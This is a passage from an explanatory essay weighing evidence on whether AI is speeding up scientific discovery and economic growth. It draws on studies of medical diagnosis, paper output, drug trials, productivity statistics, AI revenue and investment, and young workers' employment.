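That last difference could turn the benefit into harm. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a system catches 83% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it would find 83 of the 100 who are ill and raise 4,995 false alarms, which might lead to unnecessary scans or biopsies. This problem can't show up in the journal cases because every patient in them is ill.

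The study is strong evidence that AI can reason through a written case better than most generalists. Showing that AI improves patients' health would require a trial in which hospitals randomly assign patients to care with or without it and compare their health months later. Even a successful trial would show better care, not faster discovery, because a correct diagnosis applies existing medical knowledge.

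### The output of whole fields

If AI speeds up science as a whole, it should eventually change what entire fields produce. Papers are the easiest output to count, but AI makes them easier to write whether or not researchers have more findings to report.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this with more than two million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They trained software to recognise abstracts that AI had helped write. They treated an author's first such paper as the point when the author began using AI, then compared the author's later output with that of similar researchers who showed no sign of using it. Output rose by about a third in the repository that covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half in the repositories for biology and for the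 social sciences.

These gains in paper output needn't involve faster discovery. If writing takes a quarter of a researcher's time and AI removes all of it, output rises by a third, even though every experiment takes as long as before. Researchers can also divide the same findings among more papers. Some may start using AI when they already have several papers to write, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

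The study also found that good writing had become a worse sign of good research. More complex writing went with a better chance of later publication in a journal among papers without signs of AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Editors and readers who used polished prose to filter papers have therefore lost an easy signal while the number of papers is growing.

More output per scientist also may not broaden what science covers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The study covers decades of older AI methods as well as chatbots, and successful laboratories may simply have adopted AI sooner.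 Still, AI could be drawing scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where it works best.

Research productivity is a more meaningful measure because it is calculated from results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. To allow for differences in skill and equipment, the paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. By the end of the study period, maintaining the historical pace of chip improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

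If AI were transforming science, this long decline should slow or reverse, but whether it appears to will depend on how economists count AI. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year. Their laboratory then spends as much on AI as 1,500 more researchers would cost, and the rate of improvement doubles to 10%. Research productivity has doubled per person but fallen by a fifth per unit of spending. The first figure shows how much people are getting done, and the second shows whether ideas have become cheaper to find. The simplest sign of acceleration is still the rise from 5% to 10%, but yearly growth rates are noisy, so in most fields it would take several years to distinguish such a rise from chance.

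### Where checking is slow

The wait is even longer in drug development, where clinical trials and regulatory review usually take most of a decade and only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. Drugs approved in 2026 mostly reflect discoveries made before ChatGPT existed. Approvals also vary widely from year to year for reasons unrelated to discovery methods. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 37 new drugs in 2022 and 55 in 2023, a rise far too sudden for a change in those methods to explain.

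The early stages of drug development give a sooner but less reliable signal. Companies can report how many AI-designed drugs enter trials, but a larger number might only mean that candidates are cheaper to make. Success rates are more informative. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of such drugs passed the first phase, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which is close to the historical average, though the sample was small.

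The first phase of clinical trials mainly tests safety, and the second gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works. The early results therefore suggested that AI was better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which biological process to target. A rising success rate in the second phase would be a much better sign of progress in medicine than more drug candidates.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If finding a drug takes four years, and trials and review take eight, even instantaneous discovery would cut the total only from twelve years to eight. AI could raise the number of successful drugs much more by choosing better ones to test than by speeding up discovery. If one in five passed instead of one in ten, approvals would double without any trial going faster.

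Similar limits apply wherever progress depends on natural processes or other people. A proof checker can check a proof in minutes, but a new alloy has to survive years of stress and a crop has to grow. AI can run more experiments at once or predict which ones are worth running, but some waiting remains. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology would therefore expect progress in medicine to lag well behind progress in mathematics. Someone who expects rapid transformation could reply that accurate simulations will eventually replace many of the slow tests, as they already have in parts of engineering.

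The evidence up to December 2026 fits both views. Mathematics has sped up in at least one respect, the solving of long-standing problems, while people still direct AI research. An early part of the fourth stage has therefore arrived before the third. We can learn little yet from the lack of a comparable surge in new medicines, because even a large improvement in drug discovery during 2026 would hardly show in approvals before the 2030s.

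## Economic statistics

Economic statistics respond even more slowly than drug approvals, because they add up every industry, including many that AI has hardly touched. But the fourth stage concerns the whole economy, so only economy-wide figures can confirm that we have reached it.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asks how economic statistics would behave if growth were about to accelerate sharply. He defines an economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make the economy grow faster and faster.

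Whether that can happen depends on how well machines replace people. If a company keeps buying computers for the same ten employees, each extra computer adds less, because nobody has time to use it. If the computers can do the employees' work themselves, this limit disappears, and the company can spend its earnings on more computers, which earn money for still more. Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital gets 1% cheaper relative to labour. Above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it gets cheaper, and growth can produce further growth. Below 1, the shortage of people limits growth. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to a ρ of zero in the earlier formula for research effort.

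The table compares recent American figures with four of the signs Nordhaus looked for. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) and, for chips, Todd.

| Series | If an explosion were near | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | 2.4% over the latest year, against an average of 2.2% since 1947 |
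| Capital's share of income | Heads towards 100% | Still rising; labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Computing equipment's share of all business equipment | Keeps rising | Back at its level of the early 2000s, after falling until 2015 |
| Price of capital | Falls faster and faster | Rent for AI chips rose about 30% in four months |

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. A few series, including capital's share of income, were moving toward the boundary, but so slowly that the economy would have needed about a century or more to reach it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* quotes his conclusion that "the economic singularity is not near". The lab now follows 12 indicators of its own to answer the same question. In May 2026 it found no evidence of transformation in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two.

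Productivity, measured as output per hour in American businesses outside farming, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain all of the improvement over the previous cycle.

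Capital's share of income is one of the two indicators that Stanford rates as strong evidence. It got that rating because it keeps growing, but it was already growing long before language models existed, and economists have other explanations, such as the market power of large companies. The latest year fits the trend, as hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation while productivity rose 2.4%. Even if capital's share grew by one percentage point a year from about 47% today, it would take more than three decades to reach 80%. A much faster rise would be better evidence than a new record high.

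The price of chips is the hardest indicator to interpret. Nordhaus expected capital to get cheaper, and the price of computing power did fall by about 30% a year until early 2026. Todd argues that a rise, rather than a fall, could be the warning sign. If a chip can do an office worker's job, companies should bid up its rent towards what that worker earns. An Nvidia H100 rents for about $2 an hour, while an American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so a chip that fully replaced one such worker would be worth 25 times its rent.

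Both arguments can be right over different periods. Chip factories take years to build, so a surge in demand raises rents first, and prices fall once supply catches up. But rents would also rise if companies hoarded chips for customers who never came, so a few months of higher rents can't show that AI is replacing workers.

### Why output moves late

Suppose it costs $100 to produce a basket of goods, and $5 of that pays for one task, such as processing documents. If AI cuts the cost of that task tenfold, to $0.50, the basket costs $95.50. The same resources now produce 100/95.5 = 1.047 baskets, so total output rises by only about 5% despite the tenfold fall in the task's cost. The table shows how the gain depends on the task's share of costs.

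| AI makes the task | 5% of costs | 20% of costs | 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times cheaper | +2.6% | +11% | +33% |
| 10 times cheaper | +4.7% | +22% | +82% |
| 100 times cheaper | +5.2% | +25% | +98% |
| Free | +5.3% | +25% | +100% |

Once a task is ten times cheaper, further improvement adds little to output, which grows much more when AI takes over additional tasks. If the 4.7% gain took ten years to spread through the economy, it would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

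The calculation assumes that people keep using the task in the same proportion to everything else. If they used so much more of it that it still made up 5% of spending, output would rise by 12%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that tasks are mostly complements, so the least productive tasks limit total output. In their model of American business, they froze the list of automated tasks as it was in 1950 but let machines keep improving at those tasks. This removed almost all growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain). By this account, AI that kept getting better at coding would do little for the economy unless AI also spread to other work.

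Technology takes time to spread, even when it works. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at the same rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

Office work has no such price barrier, but companies have to change how they work. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. These companies had already chosen to pay for AI, so a typical company is probably further behind.

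Official figures also understate progress while companies are reorganising and overstate it afterwards. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 employees, each of whom produces one unit a month. For a year, ten of them stop producing and redesign the work around AI. Measured output per employee falls to 0.9, because the statistics mostly don't count a better way of working as an investment. The following year all 100 return to production and make 1.2 units each a month. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2, although the real improvement is a fifth, from 1 to 1.2.

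Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that if statisticians had counted the hidden investments that went with computers and software, American total factor productivity in 2017 would have been about 16% higher than the official figure. But people can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing number. Weak productivity could mean that companies are investing in AI or that AI isn't much use to them, and productivity figures alone can't show which.

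In early 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff from AI had begun. According to SmarterX, his *Financial Times* essay cited productivity growth of 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The more recent figure of 2.4% is still good by that standard, but growth should have kept rising if the economy were on the steep part of the J-curve. Productivity also commonly grows quickly for a year or two without any new technology.

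Revisions make short periods even less reliable as evidence of an AI boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% when new data on output came in. In early 2026 it had raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. But by December it was describing 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020, so it had apparently lowered the 5.2% by then.

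How long a change in productivity growth takes to show in the statistics depends mostly on its size. Suppose quarterly growth rates vary by about 3 percentage points around an underlying rate of 2%. If the underlying rate rises to 3%, it will take about 36 quarters, or nine years, for the average to be two standard errors above the old rate. If it rises to 5%, it will take only one year. Productivity statistics are therefore poor at detecting a modest boost from AI, but they would almost certainly show an explosion once it reached the economy.

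Some benefits never appear in the statistics because nobody pays for them. If someone asks a free chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, that person is better off but GDP falls by $300. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have no price either. The economist Michael Spence, interviewed in *Now you see it, now you don’t* (Khanna, 2026), thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. This is plausible for advice, entertainment and pure science, but less plausible for an explosion in which machines build more machines, because people would buy and sell most of what those machines produced.

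### Revenue, spending and use

Other series react within weeks or months. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because customers have to decide that the product is worth the money, so a company can't easily game it by training on the right questions. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster still in early 2026, partly because Anthropic made up more of the total. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, equivalent to 81-fold growth over a year. Todd doubted this could last because there were not enough chips to serve so many customers.

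Revenue can understate how quickly use is growing. If the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold in a year and revenue grows fivefold, customers could buy 65 times as much work of that quality, though in practice they spend much of the money on better models.

AI revenue is also a weak indicator of total output. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI and charges its clients the same as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the law firm's falls by the same amount. GDP grows only if the firm serves more clients or does better work, or if the staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful to someone, but it can grow quickly from a small base for years without changing national growth much.

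Capital spending is larger, and it reflects expectations about the future. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper on the five biggest builders of data centres, which spent about $380 billion in 2025. The paper estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. In its model, average economic growth would have to rise from 2% to 7% to justify such spending.

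If the model is right, that is an estimate of what the companies believe, but they could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed for years. A company may also build because it fears losing to a rival, even if it doubts that the whole industry will earn its money back.

GDP can also boom because companies are building data centres, whether or not AI succeeds. A $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported chips adds $4 billion to American GDP during construction, even if it later stands idle. AI itself adds to output only once customers use the data centre.

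Total factor productivity helps to separate growth that comes from installing more equipment from growth that comes from greater efficiency. Because capital earns about 47% of income, a 2% rise in capital per hour of work would account for about 0.9 points of the year's 2.4% growth in output per hour, leaving about 1.5 points for total factor productivity. If companies were only installing more equipment, capital's contribution would grow. If AI were making the whole economy more efficient, total factor productivity should grow faster too, but Stanford found no break from its recent trend.

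Usage data show where in the economy people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index records how people use Claude in hundreds of occupations and in every American state. It also distinguishes automation, where people hand over a whole task, from augmentation, where they work on it with Claude. A shift towards automation across many occupations would be an early sign that AI was replacing work instead of assisting with it.

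The index covers only one company's customers, and a task's share of conversations can fall even when people use Claude for it more. Suppose programming accounts for 40 of 100 conversations. If the total triples to 300 and programming rises to 90, its share falls from 40% to 30% even though the number of programming conversations has more than doubled. The number of conversations can also mislead. Someone who used to work through a report in ten conversations may now delegate it in one, so the count falls as AI does more of the work. The index doesn't measure the quality of the finished work, which trials on real work try to assess.

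### Jobs for young workers

Companies usually stop hiring before they lay people off, so employment of young people may react to AI before employment as a whole. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. For example, if the less exposed group had grown from 100 workers to 105, the exposed group would have shrunk from 100 to 85. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

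Several details suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. The gap has widened steadily, comes mainly from reduced hiring, and is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. It remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early, descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

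A gap of this size can easily go unnoticed in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample in late 2022, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38% of jobs at all ages. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 3% of all workers would be both young and in the most exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among them would equal about half a percent of total employment, which is consistent with the study's finding of no economy-wide job losses.

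Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in a government household survey. They focused on June to August 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. New graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

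The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café adds to the gap in exposed occupations but not to unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, offers some support for this explanation. It found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees was initially five percentage points lower, and earnings were 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

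Small samples may also hide changes in employment. If a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates in each of two summers and 7% are unemployed, the margin of error for the change in the unemployment rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so the survey could miss a rise from 7% to 8.5%. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

The dispute over causes is harder to settle, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs people can do from home. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work, and the Stanford lab's note cites another study in which remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. Comparing companies would be a better test, since an effect of AI should be strongest where companies have adopted it, but this evidence also conflicts. In American data described in the note,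 junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with those that did not. In Denmark, changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether they encouraged the use of AI.

Fewer jobs for junior programmers would not show that the economy is close to the fourth stage, even if AI is the main cause. Earlier technologies also removed entry-level work, and economic growth stayed in its usual range. A better sign of transformation would be if job losses spread to experienced workers and across many occupations while output grew faster.

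### Whether diffusion sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect economic statistics to move slowly for reasons that better models can't remove. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes three stages, in which new AI methods are invented, useful products are developed, and people and organisations change how they work. The last stage sets the pace, as it did with electricity, which took decades to benefit factories fully because owners first had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, rules and caution slow adoption further. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity was, meaning that its effects would be important but would unfold over decades, giving institutions time to adapt.

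Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reach a similar conclusion about growth, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They show that such an explosion can lead to explosive economic growth in a textbook growth model, but only if several conditions hold at once: AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, people keep spending on what it automates, companies invest and find buyers, cyberattacks don't destroy the gains, and automated research makes technology improve explosively.

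The second condition is the weak-link problem again. When automated goods become cheap, people may spend the money they save on land, personal care or live performances, none of which AI makes much more plentiful. Moll and Imas consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7% a year would double the size of an economy in 15 years. They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

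People who expect AI research to accelerate first can accept nearly all of this without being reassured by ordinary GDP figures. AI research happens at a few companies that employ a tiny part of the workforce and are unusually willing to reorganise around their own product. They can improve training methods without a regulator's approval or a new factory. If software improved thirtyfold in the year after full automation, as one of the growth models allows, statisticians might still be revising the first quarter's figures when the year ended. Productivity growth of 2.4% therefore doesn't rule out the second stage, or even the third.

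Economic theory supports the distinction. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth and cut labour's share of income. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it. This also weakens the more dramatic forecasts, because even if AI does nearly all AI research, the economy may stay much as it is until AI can also make physical goods and deliver services.

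The main disagreement is about how long that delay would last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to remain the bottleneck however capable AI becomes. The counterargument is that a sufficiently capable system might help design its own products, train the staff who use them, and run new companies with no old habits to change. New companies still have to win customers and meet regulations, so such a system would probably shorten the delay more in software than in hospitals.

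The table sets out what each view implies for the series in this section.

| Series | Diffusion sets the pace | AI research accelerates first |
|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Grows fast, then slows as each new customer takes longer to win over | Keeps growing as fast as the supply of chips allows |
| Capital spending | Levels off if revenue falls short | Keeps rising, with a growing share of chips going to AI research |
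| Use by task | Spreads gradually, with people closely involved | Shifts quickly to delegating whole projects, first at AI companies |
| Employment | Some occupations shrink over many years while others grow | Little change at first, then losses at all levels of experience |
| Capital's share of income | Drifts upwards, if it moves at all | Ordinary at first, then rises by several points a year |
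| Productivity and GDP | Improve modestly over decades | Ordinary at first, then grow faster than ever before |

Both views predict unremarkable productivity in 2026, so the figures so far are not evidence for either. Revenue and delegated use should distinguish the two views sooner than productivity does, because they can change within months. If growth stayed near 2% for another ten years while AI did almost all AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the economy, though not necessarily about the pace of AI. Several years of growth above 10% would be very hard to reconcile with their view.
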